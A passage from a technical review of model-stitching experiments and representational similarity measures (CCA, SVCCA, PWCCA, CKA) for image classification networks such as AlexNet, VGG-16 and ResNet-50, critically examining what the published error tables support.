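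The errors in the Places column then rise steadily. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that C1 and C2 are generic image codes, while C5 is more specific to the task. They also point out that even the worst error, 65%, is far better than chance.

The Places column alone does not quite support the conclusion about tasks, because the ImageNet sender also loses 7 points at C5, and it was trained on the same task as AlexNet. The comparison between the two columns is better evidence. From C1 to C5, the Places sender loses 0, 1, 4, 8 and 15 points more than the ImageNet sender. For the sender trained on both datasets, the extra loss is only 0, 0, 1, 3 and 2 points. A change of training data therefore costs almost nothing at C1 and C2 and a lot at C5, and most of the cost at C5 disappears when the sender has also seen ImageNet. (The two datasets differ in their photographs as well as in their labels, so "task-specific"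 has to cover both.)

The number of weights in E can hardly explain the pattern. C2 and C5 both have 256 channels, so E has the same number of weights at both layers for a given filter width, yet the Places sender loses 4 points at C2 and 22 at C5.

Lenc's thesis contains a repeat of the experiment with CNET as the ImageNet sender. He trained each stitching layer three times from different random values, and added the fully connected layers F6 and F7. AlexNet's own error was 42.5%, and the points lost were:

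| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C2 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| C3 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| C4 | 3.6 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| C5 | 5.0 | 18.9 | 8.1 |
| F6 | 7.0 | 24.9 | 12.3 |
| F7 | 4.8 | 32.9 | 13.7 |

The standard deviation across the three runs was below one point in every case. The averages changed between 2015 and 2018, by about 3 points for the Places sender at C5, but the gap in loss between the two senders hardly changed. The Places sender lost 4, 8 and 15 points more than the ImageNet sender at C3, C4 and C5 in 2015, and 3.8, 7.4 and 13.9 points more in the repeat. Comparing the two senders seems to cancel much of the effect of whatever changed in the training.

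For the ImageNet sender, the loss does not rise steadily with depth, since it is larger at C2 than at C3 and at F6 than at F7. So depth alone does not make two networks incompatible, and late layers specialised in the same task can still fit together fairly well. For the Places sender, the results keep getting worse through F7, where the stitched network classifies only a quarter of the photographs correctly.

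At F6 and F7, the stitching layer maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers and has about 16.8 million weights, more than a quarter as many as AlexNet itself. Training a layer this large on labels can build new features as well as translate old ones, so a low error at F6 or F7 would be weaker evidence of compatibility than the same error at C2, where the stitching layer is much smaller.

### Recovering labels instead of features

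As in the equivariance tests, E is trained on the task loss, so the experiment doesn't directly test equivalence as defined. It tests whether AlexNet's late layers can predict the right label from E φ(x), but never compares E φ(x) with φ′(x).

The definition implies the test if the match is exact. If E φ(x) = φ′(x) for every image, then ψ′(E φ(x)) = ψ′(φ′(x)), so the stitched network gives the same class scores as AlexNet and the penalty is zero. But a zero penalty does not imply an exact match. Suppose a sender separates the 1,000 classes well at some late layer. E might then turn its features for every photograph of a tabby cat into the activations that AlexNet produces for one particular tabby. As long as AlexNet classifies that tabby correctly, the stitched network classifies all the photographs correctly, even though E has discarded the pose, fur and background of each one.

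This could not happen at C1, because a weighted sum of edge responses cannot distinguish a tabby cat from a teapot. AlexNet's frozen layers still have to do most of the recognition after that point. The test therefore differs more from the definition for late cuts than for early ones.

Bansal and colleagues describe the test more modestly than the 2015 definition does. They write that, for a fully connected network and a linear stitching layer, stitching tests whether a linear map can turn the sender's features into the receiver's, but only in the subspace that matters for a low loss. This may be the part one cares about for classification, but matching it is a weaker condition than having the "same visual information", which Lenc and Vedaldi said in their abstract they would test for.

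Error rates also don't show which images a network gets wrong. AlexNet is right about 57% of the validation images, and so is the network stitched at C1, but this would be possible even if both networks were right about only 14% of the images. Equivalent representations would lead to the same mistakes as well as the same successes. So little overlap is very unlikely here, and there is later evidence that the distinction between matching accuracy and matching outputs has little effect in practice. Csiszárik and colleagues trained some stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's own outputs and others to predict the correct labels. The results of the two methods were highly correlated, and their main findings did not depend on which one they used.

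Whether E is fitted to the receiver's activations or trained on the task matters much more. Csiszárik and colleagues call the first method, which the definition requires, direct matching, and the second, which was used in 2015, task-loss matching. In their networks, direct matching did significantly worse on the task than task-loss matching and failed badly at several layers. A low error after task-loss training therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear map can reproduce the receiver's activations well enough for the late layers to use them.

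### Comparisons that the 2015 table lacks

Yosinski and colleagues had retrained the late layers of a network on top of its own early layers, and found that performance dropped even though a perfect solution existed. The same check is easy to do with stitching, by joining AlexNet's early layers to its own late layers through a randomly initialised E. The best E is then the identity, so any drop in performance comes from training E and not from a difference between networks. Lenc and Vedaldi did not include this check in the 2015 experiment, but added it in 2018.

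Without it, it is hard to tell whether the 3 points that the ImageNet sender loses at C2, C3 and C4 reflect a real difference between the two networks or a failure of gradient descent to reach the best map. At C5, the Places sender loses 22 points, while the ImageNet sender loses only 7 with the same receiver and the same kind of map, so a general failure of training is unlikely to account for the other 15.

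The experiment also lacks an untrained sender, with random weights. This control would matter most at C1, where all three senders score zero. If random filters did nearly as well there, the zeros would have little to do with training and would instead reflect how easily a linear map can build edge filters out of almost anything. Yosinski and colleagues also tried random early layers under retrained late ones. Accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was near chance from the third, though they caution that training failed to converge in the deeper cases and that better settings might have helped. Their result is only indirect evidence about stitching, because their late layers were free to adapt and they used no stitching layer. Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network in 2021 and found a high penalty, especially at late layers.

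Every stitched network in the table feeds another network's early layers into AlexNet's later layers. Nobody stitched AlexNet's early layers into the Places network and measured how well the result recognised scenes. For the ImageNet pair, the reverse direction would probably give similar results, since the two networks share their training data and nearly all of their design. That reasoning doesn't extend to the Places network, which was trained to classify scenes rather than objects. The 2015 results are compatible with AlexNet's early layers keeping most of the information a scene classifier needs, because many scenes are recognisable from the objects in them, but also with those layers discarding the overall layout.

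The experiment shows that AlexNet's late layers can use features from a network they were never trained with, once a linear map has translated them. At C1, a 1×1 map would have only 9,312 parameters, far too few to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, yet it would reduce the error from above 99% to 43%. Even at C5, the error with the ImageNet sender is 50%. Most of the incompatibility between two networks trained on the same task must therefore lie in the order, scale and mixing of their channels, the kind of difference that Lenc and Vedaldi had called "just apparent". Their 2015 summary also calls the early layers interchangeable "and hence equivalent". The evidence supports only the weaker claim that Bansal and colleagues later made from the same table, that certain early layers of the Places network are compatible with AlexNet.

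## The 2018 study of stitching across depths and architectures

The 2015 experiment joined networks only at matching layers, and every sender had nearly the same design as AlexNet. Lenc and Vedaldi dropped both restrictions in the journal version, published online in May 2018 and in a 2019 volume. They stitched every layer of one network to every other layer of the same network, and also stitched AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to one another.

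### Covering in one direction

The journal version separates covering from equivalence because a deep layer and a shallow one, or a strong network and a weak one, may be related in only one direction. Lenc and Vedaldi say that φ covers φ′, written φ → φ′, when a simple map E recovers φ′ from φ. The arrow is meant to express that φ contains at least as much information as φ′.

This relation is a pre-order, which means it is reflexive and transitive. It is reflexive because every representation covers itself through the identity map. It is transitive because if φ covers φ′ and φ′ covers φ″, applying the two maps in sequence shows that φ covers φ″. Different representations can cover each other, as φ and 2φ do, just as two people of the same height are each at least as tall as the other. A partial order would not allow such ties, but Lenc and Vedaldi need them because they call two representations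 equivalent when each covers the other.

Both properties hold for exact linear maps. The experiments measure top-1 error after training, though, and neither property carries over perfectly to that measure.

### Every layer of one network to every other

For the all-pairs test, Lenc and Vedaldi used CNET, the AlexNet variant that had served as the ImageNet sender. They cut it at eight places, five between the filters and the ReLU in C1 to C5, and three after the pooling steps P1, P2 and P5, which follow the ReLU. This gave 64 stitched networks. As in the repeat of the AlexNet experiment, they trained each stitching layer three times, at a learning rate of 0.01. Before this training, the error was 100% in every case.

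The average errors below come from Lenc's thesis. Each row is a sender cut and each column a receiver cut, so the entry in row C4, column C2 is the error of a network that runs up to C4, passes through the stitching layer and continues from just after C2. CNET's own error is 42.5%.

| Sender up to | C1 | P1 | C2 | P2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
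| P1 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 58.8 | 63.3 | 81.8 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 99.1 |
| C2 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 70.5 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 95.7 |
| P2 | 52.8 | 48.6 | 46.1 | 43.9 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 60.8 | 74.4 |
| C3 | 51.6 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 76.3 |
| C4 | 50.5 | 47.7 | 45.6 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| C5 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 59.2 |
| P5 | 67.3 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 43.3 |

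On the diagonal, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched each layer to itself, a control that the 2015 experiment lacked. The loss caused only by training E ranges from 0.5 points at C1 to 3.4 at C2.

When CNET is stitched to itself as a control, it loses 0.5, 3.4, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9 points at C1 to C5. At every layer, this is at least half of what it lost when it fed AlexNet. The comparison is rough because the two receivers are not identical, but much of the apparent difference between the networks seems to come from fitting the map. Subtracting the control leaves a difference of about two points at most. For the Places sender at C5, however, it leaves 16 of the 18.9 points.

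Lenc and Vedaldi attribute the loss on the diagonal to the fragile co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues had described, but the cause may simply be noise from a constant learning rate. If starting E from the identity made as little difference here as in their other results, training began at the perfect solution and drifted away from it, which seems more consistent with noise than with a search that got stuck.

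Above the diagonal, the stitched network skips layers, which can greatly increase its error. Skipping C2 and its pooling step (P1 to P2) raises the error to 63.3%, while skipping C3 alone (P2 to C3) raises it only to 47.5%. Without C3, C4 and C5 (P2 to C5), the network still classifies 39% of the images correctly.

Some of this increase in error is unrelated to whether the features match. Stitching between C1 and P1 skips only the ReLU, a normalisation step and pooling, and no filters, yet the error is 93.8%. The filters of C1, the stitching layer and the filters of C2 merge into a single linear step without the ReLU. The stitching layer also shrinks the grid from 55×55 to 27×27 by keeping one position in four, whereas max-pooling would have kept the largest value in each window.

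The 47.5% error for P2 to C3 is also a clue to the width of E's filters, which neither the paper nor the thesis states. As Lenc and Vedaldi describe CNET, only C3's 3×3 filters lie between these two cuts. A stitching layer with 3×3 filters could copy them exactly, and the error should then be close to the 44.6% of C3 stitched to itself. The measured error is almost three points higher, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This suggests 1×1 filters, although a poorly trained 3×3 layer would give the same result.

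### Deep features in early layers

Below the diagonal, the stitched network runs some of its layers twice. This usually adds little error, even though a layer such as C3 has never received anything like the output of C4. Feeding the output of C4 back in at C2 gives an error of 45.6%, slightly lower than stitching C2 to itself. Stitching C5 to P2 gives 45.5%. The error rises sharply only when the output of the last layers goes back to the beginning, as with P5 to C1 at 67.3%.

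Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that a linear map can "undo" the effect of several layers. They suggest that although layers do complicated things, such as removing nuisance factors, an equivalent version of the input is easy to reconstruct from their output. They summarize this by saying that deep layers cover earlier ones, but not the other way round.

The layer sizes make it doubtful that the map undoes anything. Lenc and Vedaldi note that deeper layers have more channels, so E reduces the number of dimensions. This is true at each position, but deeper layers also have far fewer positions. C4 has 64,896 numbers per image, while C2 has 186,624. A linear map from C4 can therefore fill at most about a third of C2's dimensions, and it fills in the missing positions by blending their neighbours. Unless photographs use only a small part of C2's range, most of the detail C2 normally carries is lost,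 yet classification is as accurate as before. P5 has only 9,216 numbers, compared with 290,400 at C1, and the network still classifies a third of the images correctly.

Lenc and Vedaldi also tried a harder version of the test, in which they reconstructed the pixels themselves and fed them to the whole network, but the error stayed above 94%. This failure may reflect the limits of the map as much as a loss of information. Although C1 is only a linear function of the pixels, it has 96 channels, so the map can represent a vertical edge by setting a value in one of them. To get the same response from pixels, the map would have to produce the edge itself, using three colour channels and a grid enlarged from a much coarser one.

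Across the three runs, the standard deviation is usually 0.2 points or less for good stitches and grows as the results get worse, reaching 20.8 points for C2 to C3. One exception is C5 to C4, which averages 53.9% with a deviation of 14.3 points, while the neighbouring cells are stable and below 49%. Two runs at about 45% and one above 70% would give these numbers. In that case, a single run at about 45% would have made the two layers look incompatible.

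The measured losses are also not very transitive. Feeding P5 into C4 loses 4.9 points and feeding C4 into C1 loses 8.0, but feeding P5 into C1 loses 24.8, nearly twice the sum. This can happen because a map trained on the task loss does not have to produce the activations that the next map was trained on. One therefore can't chain the results together to predict an untested pair.

### AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50

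Networks of different designs have no obvious matching layers, so Lenc and Vedaldi again tried every pair of layers. This time they reported one error for each pair, without standard deviations.

The best-known result has VGG-16 as the sender and AlexNet as the receiver. VGG-16's last pooling layer, stitched to AlexNet's last pooling layer, gives an error of 34.9%, compared with 42.5% for AlexNet alone. AlexNet's three fully connected layers, which never saw VGG-16 in training, therefore classify better with its features than with the ones they grew up with. The stitching penalty is negative, at minus 7.6 points. (The 2021 groups built experiments on this effect, which *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) sums up as "more data, width, or time is better".)

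Features from VGG-16's last pooling layer also work well when fed into earlier layers of AlexNet. The error is 35.1% at C5, 35.8% at C4, 36.8% at C3 and 39.9% at C2. It rises with each additional AlexNet layer the features pass through, but even at C2 it is lower than AlexNet's own error. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that the good results may come partly from a similarity between AlexNet's last three convolutional layers and VGG-16's fourth block, all of which use 3×3 filters. This can't explain the best result, because a network stitched at the last pooling layer doesn't use those AlexNet layers.

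A negative penalty fits badly with the definition of covering. If the map reproduced AlexNet's activations exactly, the error would equal AlexNet's, so the lower error proves that the map produces something different, which AlexNet's late layers can use better. One can reasonably say that VGG-16 has everything AlexNet needs for this task, but that doesn't mean the map recovers φ′.

In the other direction, AlexNet covers VGG-16 only in part. The best of the 80 combinations, from C1 to the end of VGG-16's first block, has an error of 41.7%, which is 13 points higher than VGG-16's and barely lower than AlexNet's. Between the two last pooling layers, the error is 56.0%. Feeding deep layers into early ones worked within CNET, but feeding AlexNet's P5 into VGG-16's first block gives an error of 98.5%. Lenc and Vedaldi think the constrained form of the map may be the cause.

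According to the summary of key findings, ResNet-50 layers cover VGG-16 layers well when ResNet-50 is the sender and VGG-16 the receiver, but the detailed results section reports that they fail to do so in most cases and perform well only at the top. The measured errors support the results section. Only six of the 50 combinations come within ten points of VGG-16's 28.5% error, and all six use one of ResNet-50's last two blocks. The best combination, from the last block to the end of VGG-16's fifth block, has an error of 31.4%.

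Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that ResNet-50's final layers are more similar to VGG-16's top convolutional layers than to its fully connected layers. They may be right, but readers can't check the comparison because the paper lists no results for stitches into the fully connected layers.

Stitching failed in the reverse direction. With VGG-16 as sender and ResNet-50 as receiver, the error never fell below 90%. Lenc and Vedaldi suppose that VGG-16's features are incompatible because it lacks residual connections, the shortcuts around groups of layers in ResNet-50.

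This explanation does not work at ResNet-50's last cut. After the last block there are no residual connections, only an average over the 7×7 grid and one fully connected layer, both linear. With E in front, the stitched network is a linear classifier on VGG-16's averaged features. The frozen layer hardly restricts what this classifier can compute, because it has 2,048 inputs and only 1,000 outputs, so E can make it compute almost any linear function of VGG-16's 512 channels. AlexNet's late layers classify 65% of the images correctly from those same channels, so it would be very strange if no linear classifier reached 10%. If "all cases" includes this cut, a failure of training is a more likely cause than incompatible features, and training may also have failed at the other cuts.

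Several results for stitching VGG-16 into AlexNet raise similar doubts. Stitching the end of VGG-16's fifth block to AlexNet's last pooling layer gives 99.9% error, which is exactly chance. Stitching from one ReLU and one pooling step later in VGG-16 gives 34.9% error, so the information was clearly present at the end of the fifth block.

### Is spatial resolution the best predictor?

Lenc and Vedaldi conclude from all these tables that layers are most compatible when their grids have the same size, and that resolution predicts compatibility better than depth does. In CNET, the cuts from P2 to C5 all have 13×13 grids, and no stitch among them has an error above 61%.

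Layers with the same resolution are usually also close together in the network and need no resampling between them, which makes the effect of resolution hard to isolate. Lenc and Vedaldi acknowledge that resampling may add an offset to the error, but they point to large differences that remain when the scaling is constant. Among CNET's 13×13 layers, for example, C4 is a much better substitute for C5 than P2 is (48.3% error against 60.8%). This example shows that depth has an effect even at constant resolution. They did not report a test that would measure the effect of resampling, such as shrinking a layer's grid, enlarging it again and stitching the layer to itself.

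The tables for different architectures support the claim less strongly than the summary implies. For 24 receiver cuts, the sender has a layer with nearly the same grid size, but such a layer gives the lowest error in only four cases. In the other 20, the best sender layer has a coarser grid than the receiver's. For example, at the end of VGG-16's third block, which has a 56×56 grid, the matching ResNet-50 block gives an error of 76.1%, while the last block, with a 7×7 grid, gives 46.5%.

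The claim holds up better when each sending layer is considered separately. For each layer of ResNet-50, the best place to enter VGG-16 has either the same grid or one twice as fine. So resolution does matter, but enlarging a coarse grid often does little harm, while shrinking a fine one often does severe harm. A fine grid also usually comes from an early layer, whose features are not developed enough for the layers that receive them. The experiments do not separate the effect of shrinking the grid from the effect of using early features.

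### Easy stitching as a warning

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry but drew a much more troubling conclusion from it. They trained 16 small residual networks with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and each network reached an accuracy above 90%. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they then stitched every block of the first into every block of the second.

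The results formed a triangle, with high accuracy, often near 90%, wherever the sender layer lay at the same relative depth as the receiver layer or deeper, even when the two were far apart. The researchers had expected a bright diagonal, with each sender layer fitting one or two receiver layers at about the same depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 gave the triangular pattern in both directions.

An overly powerful stitching layer might solve the task by itself, so the researchers repeated the test with untrained networks. Accuracy was low for nearly all stitches, except a few close to the input or the output, so the layer can't solve the task without trained networks.

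Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that enough information may remain for the map to use, either because these networks keep most of the image's detail to the end or because the map only has to pass on the class, which does not require that detail. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the map gives the receiver features quite unlike the expected ones that happen to produce the right answer, such as a generic or "average" example of a class.

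To test the second explanation, they trained another set of maps to reproduce the receiver's activations and compared the squared errors. If the ordinary maps were hacking the receiver, their output should be many orders of magnitude further from the expected activations than the new maps' output. It was usually further, but not by as much or as consistently as they had hoped, and they called the test inconclusive. The maps trained on activations classified poorly even after 30 passes through the data, whereas the ordinary maps were trained for four. They also stitched deeper layers back into the first layer and saw only a gradual loss of detail in the resulting pictures.

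*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) provided stronger evidence. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and stitched all pairs of layers within each network. Any sensible measure should find that a layer is most similar to itself. With stitching layers trained on the task loss, this held for only 64% of the layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in the transformers. With maps fitted directly to the activations, it held for every layer. Each task-trained map had started from a directly fitted one, so the task training caused the failures. Balogh and Jelasity argue that this training pushes the map's output outside the range of activations that the receiver normally gets.

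CNET fails the same check slightly. For three of the eight receiver cuts in the 2018 table (C2, C3 and C5), a deeper layer gives the lowest error, rather than the layer itself. The differences are under half a point, and the one at C2 is within the noise, but they go in the same direction that Balogh and Jelasity found.

These results weaken the explanation that the map undoes the layers in between and recovers the earlier representation. They do not invalidate the 2018 measurements, which showed that a deep layer's features can replace an early layer's in the stitched network.

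### Stitching in both directions

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) analyze the asymmetry using information theory. If any function is allowed as the map between two representations, an early layer can always be mapped to a later one, because the layers in between are such a function. The reverse usually fails because processing can discard information but never create it. Lenc and Vedaldi found the opposite for CNET.

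Restricting the maps resolves the conflict. C5 can't contain more information about an image than C2 does, since the network computes C5 from C2. But a linear map can't reproduce the computation of C3, C4 and C5, so C2 fails as a substitute for C5. When C5 replaces C2, the map only has to deliver C5's information about the class in a form that the later layers can carry forward. Covering in the 2018 sense therefore ranks representations by what a linear map and the rest of the receiver can use, rather than by information content, which was the ranking Lenc and Vedaldi had intended.

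Almudévar and Ortega call this usable information. In the notation of the earlier sections, with L for the average classification loss, the usable information that φ lacks in comparison with φ′ is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \min_{E}\, L\big(\psi'(E\,\phi)\big) - L\big(\psi'(\phi')\big)\Big)$$

where E ranges over the permitted maps. This is the stitching penalty, measured as a loss, with negative values set to zero. VGG-16's gain over AlexNet would simply count as "nothing missing".

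A single good stitch, on this account, shows only that nothing is missing in one direction. Functional similarity requires good stitches both ways. For a practical score, Almudévar and Ortega divide the accuracy of the stitched network by the receiver's own accuracy and take the smaller value of the two directions. Applied to the 2018 errors, the score gives:

| First layer | Second layer | First into second | Second into first | Score |
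|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET C3 | CNET C4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| CNET C2 | CNET C4 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| AlexNet P5 | VGG-16 P5 | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50, last block | VGG-16 P5 | 0.92 | below 0.13 | below 0.13 |

The last row is open to all the same doubts as the failed stitches into ResNet-50. Taking the minimum avoids mistaking a one-way relation for equivalence, but it makes the score as unreliable as the worse of the two training runs.

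Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks, never pairing a convolutional design with a fully connected one. The difference between the two directions was most often close to zero, probably because many pairs were neighbouring layers, but it was large for a substantial number of pairs.

The score also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, and found that two layers were nearly always at least as similar when the task was to identify the group as when it was to identify the class. So success on ImageNet's 1,000 classes extends to coarser versions of the same labels, but not to finer details such as an animal's pose.

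Requiring stitching to work in both directions does not answer the objection from Hernandez and colleagues, since both maps can produce strange but usable features. Almudévar and Ortega measured how well one layer could reconstruct another's activations. Layers that reconstructed each other well nearly always stitched well, but layers that reconstructed each other badly often did too.

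## Unit matching and similarity indices, the main alternatives to stitching

Between 2015 and 2021, most researchers who compared networks ran the same images through both, recorded the activations at a layer of each, and measured how well the two sets of activations agreed. Unlike stitching, these comparisons did not test whether the later layers of one network could use the other's activations.

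### Matching units one by one

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The networks reached nearly the same top-1 accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%, and the group asked whether they had also learned nearly the same features.

To test whether the networks had learned the same channels in a different order, Li and colleagues computed the correlation between every channel of one network and every channel in the same layer of another, over all the ImageNet validation images. At C1 this gives a 96×96 table. They then paired the channels in two ways. The looser method pairs each channel with its most correlated partner, even if another channel has the same partner. The stricter method pairs the channels one to one, choosing the pairs that maximise the total correlation.

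The two methods agree on most of the well-matched channels, but for the other channels, strict one-to-one pairing often gives much worse matches. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of channels for the same content. If one network has six channels for faces and the other has five, the sixth has to pair with an almost unrelated channel.

Many channels had no good partner, including 92% of those at C4, where no counterpart had a correlation above 0.5. Correlation misses some kinds of dependence, so the group repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one value reveals about another. The results were much the same, and seven of the eight best pairs at C1 did not change.

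A channel with no single counterpart might still be a mixture of several channels in the other network. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a 1×1 convolution from one network to the other, and compared it to the stitching layer of Lenc and Vedaldi. They trained it to reproduce the second network's activations, so it is a form of direct matching. They also penalised the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The number of nonzero weights shows how many channels of the first network are needed to predict a channel of the second.

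| Layer | Channels with no match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Lowest error with a penalty | Error with the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| C2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| C3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| C4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| C5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

At C1, a map that used an average of 4.7 channels per prediction had an error of 0.235. At C2, an average of 2.5 channels gave an error of 0.392, close to the error without a penalty. Li and colleagues concluded that the first two layers store some features in single channels and spread others over a few.

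They stopped there because from C3 onwards the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty. They could not tell whether the representations really differed or training had found a bad map.

The errors seem to be due at least partly to inadequate training. A penalty cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data, yet a moderate one lowered the error at every layer. Overfitting is unlikely to be the reason, because the map at C5 has only 65,536 weights and each image provides 169 positions to learn from. The unpenalised maps had probably not converged after their 4,500 training steps. Even with better training, the maps at deeper layers might still have been poor. The strongest penalty presumably pushes almost all the weights to zero, so the last column is roughly the error of always predicting the average. The best map's error is more than two thirds lower than that at C1, but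 only 9% lower at C5.

With an ImageNet sender, AlexNet lost only 7 points at the same depth when Lenc and Vedaldi trained the stitching layer on the task, whereas this map, fitted to activations, explained almost nothing. The experiments differ in other ways (Li and colleagues fitted their maps after the ReLU, for example), but the gap resembles the one in the flip tests, where faithful reproduction and good classification also did not go together.

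### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a much older statistical method that does not require single units to match. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per unit of the first layer, and let Y be the same for the second layer, with the average of each column subtracted. CCA takes a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y, and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the images:

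$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\ Ys)$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The similarity index is the average correlation across the pairs, a number from 0 to 1. It does not change when the units of either layer are reordered, rescaled or otherwise mixed by an invertible linear map, because the weights w and s can absorb the map.

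The plain average counts every direction equally, including those in which the activations barely vary. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first reduced each layer to the directions that together explain 99% of its variance, then applied CCA. In one fully connected layer with 512 units, 25 of the directions SVCCA selected were enough for nearly full accuracy on CIFAR-10.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all the directions but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of a layer's activations. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the result. Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to show that wider networks were more alike than narrow ones, and that networks trained on correct labels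 were more alike in their late layers than networks that memorised random labels.

### Comparing images instead of units

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that CCA ignores too many differences between layers. They proved that an index that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are images, provided that no image's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. With that many units, some invertible matrix turns any such table of activations into any other. AlexNet's C3 produces 64,896 numbers per image. If each counts as a unit, CCA cannot distinguish C3 from another such layer unless the researcher uses more than 64,896 images.

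Kornblith and colleagues' other objection to CCA is that it discards the information in the scale of each direction. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and they found that networks trained from different random initializations share their directions of greatest variance.

Their alternative, centered kernel alignment or CKA, begins with the images. For every pair of images, take the inner product of their activations, which is large when the layer responds to both in a similar way. This gives the table XXᵀ for the first layer and YYᵀ for the second, the same kind of table that Theiss and colleagues used in their XOR experiment. To see how far the two tables agree, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The sum has a simple form:

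$$\langle XX^T,\ YY^T\rangle = \mathrm{tr}(XX^TYY^T) = \|Y^TX\|_F^2$$

The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Because the columns have an average of zero, dividing YᵀX by n − 1, where n is the number of images, gives the covariances between the units of one layer and the units of the other. The sum therefore grows with the covariances between the layers. It also grows with the size of the activations, and dividing by the norm of each layer's own covariance matrix corrects for that:

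$$\mathrm{CKA}(\phi,\phi') = \frac{\|\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\phi')\|_F^2}{\|\mathrm{Cov}(\phi)\|_F\ \|\mathrm{Cov}(\phi')\|_F}$$

Linear CKA, the usual version of CKA, is the cosine of the angle between the two layers' tables of inner products, with each table read as a single long list of numbers. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no unit of one layer covaries with any unit of the other.

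Rotating the feature space means replacing X with XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity. The table becomes XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so CKA stays the same. The same is true of reflections and reorderings of the units, which are special cases of Q. Replacing X with XA, where A is a general invertible matrix, gives XAAᵀXᵀ, which is usually a different table.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a layer has 384 uncorrelated channels with equal variance, and a second layer is an exact copy except that one channel is 100 times larger. Then

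$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2 + 383}{\sqrt{384}\ \sqrt{100^4 + 383}} \approx 0.05$$

Every canonical correlation between these layers is 1, and a 1×1 stitching layer could undo the change exactly. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can produce such a copy without affecting the output. A low CKA therefore doesn't prove that two networks compute different things. Kornblith and colleagues would reply that ordinary training doesn't produce such copies, and their case for CKA depends on that claim.

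CKA and CCA are closely related, since both add up the squared overlaps between the principal directions of one layer and those of the other. CCA counts all the overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variance along both directions, so a few directions with high variance can determine almost the whole score.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for any index. Take two networks of the same design with different random starts and pick a layer in the first. The most similar layer in the second should be the one at the same position. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which averaged 89.4% accuracy, and counted how often each index found the right layer:

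| Index | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The networks had ten layers and the test left out the last, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Neither PWCCA nor plain CCA did better than that. Linear regression, which measures how well a linear map from one layer explains the variance in the other, did better but was still wrong more than half the time.

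This result greatly strengthened CKA's reputation, but it does not hold for every kind of network. In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, and every index passed. The mean CCA correlation's accuracy in matching layers rose from 1.4% in the convolutional networks to between 85.3% and 94.9% in the transformers, depending on where in each layer they read the activations. The ranges were 87.0% to 96.1% for PWCCA and 73.6% to 95.6% for linear CKA.

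Layer width is a likely reason for the contrast. All layers of these transformers are equally wide, whereas the first layer of the convolutional networks produces 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 numbers per image and later layers produce far fewer. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, two unrelated layers of 16,384 units would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about a third by chance. So CCA may fail on convolutional networks more because the layers are wide and the images too few than because it is invariant to scale.

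### Cheap, symmetric and without labels

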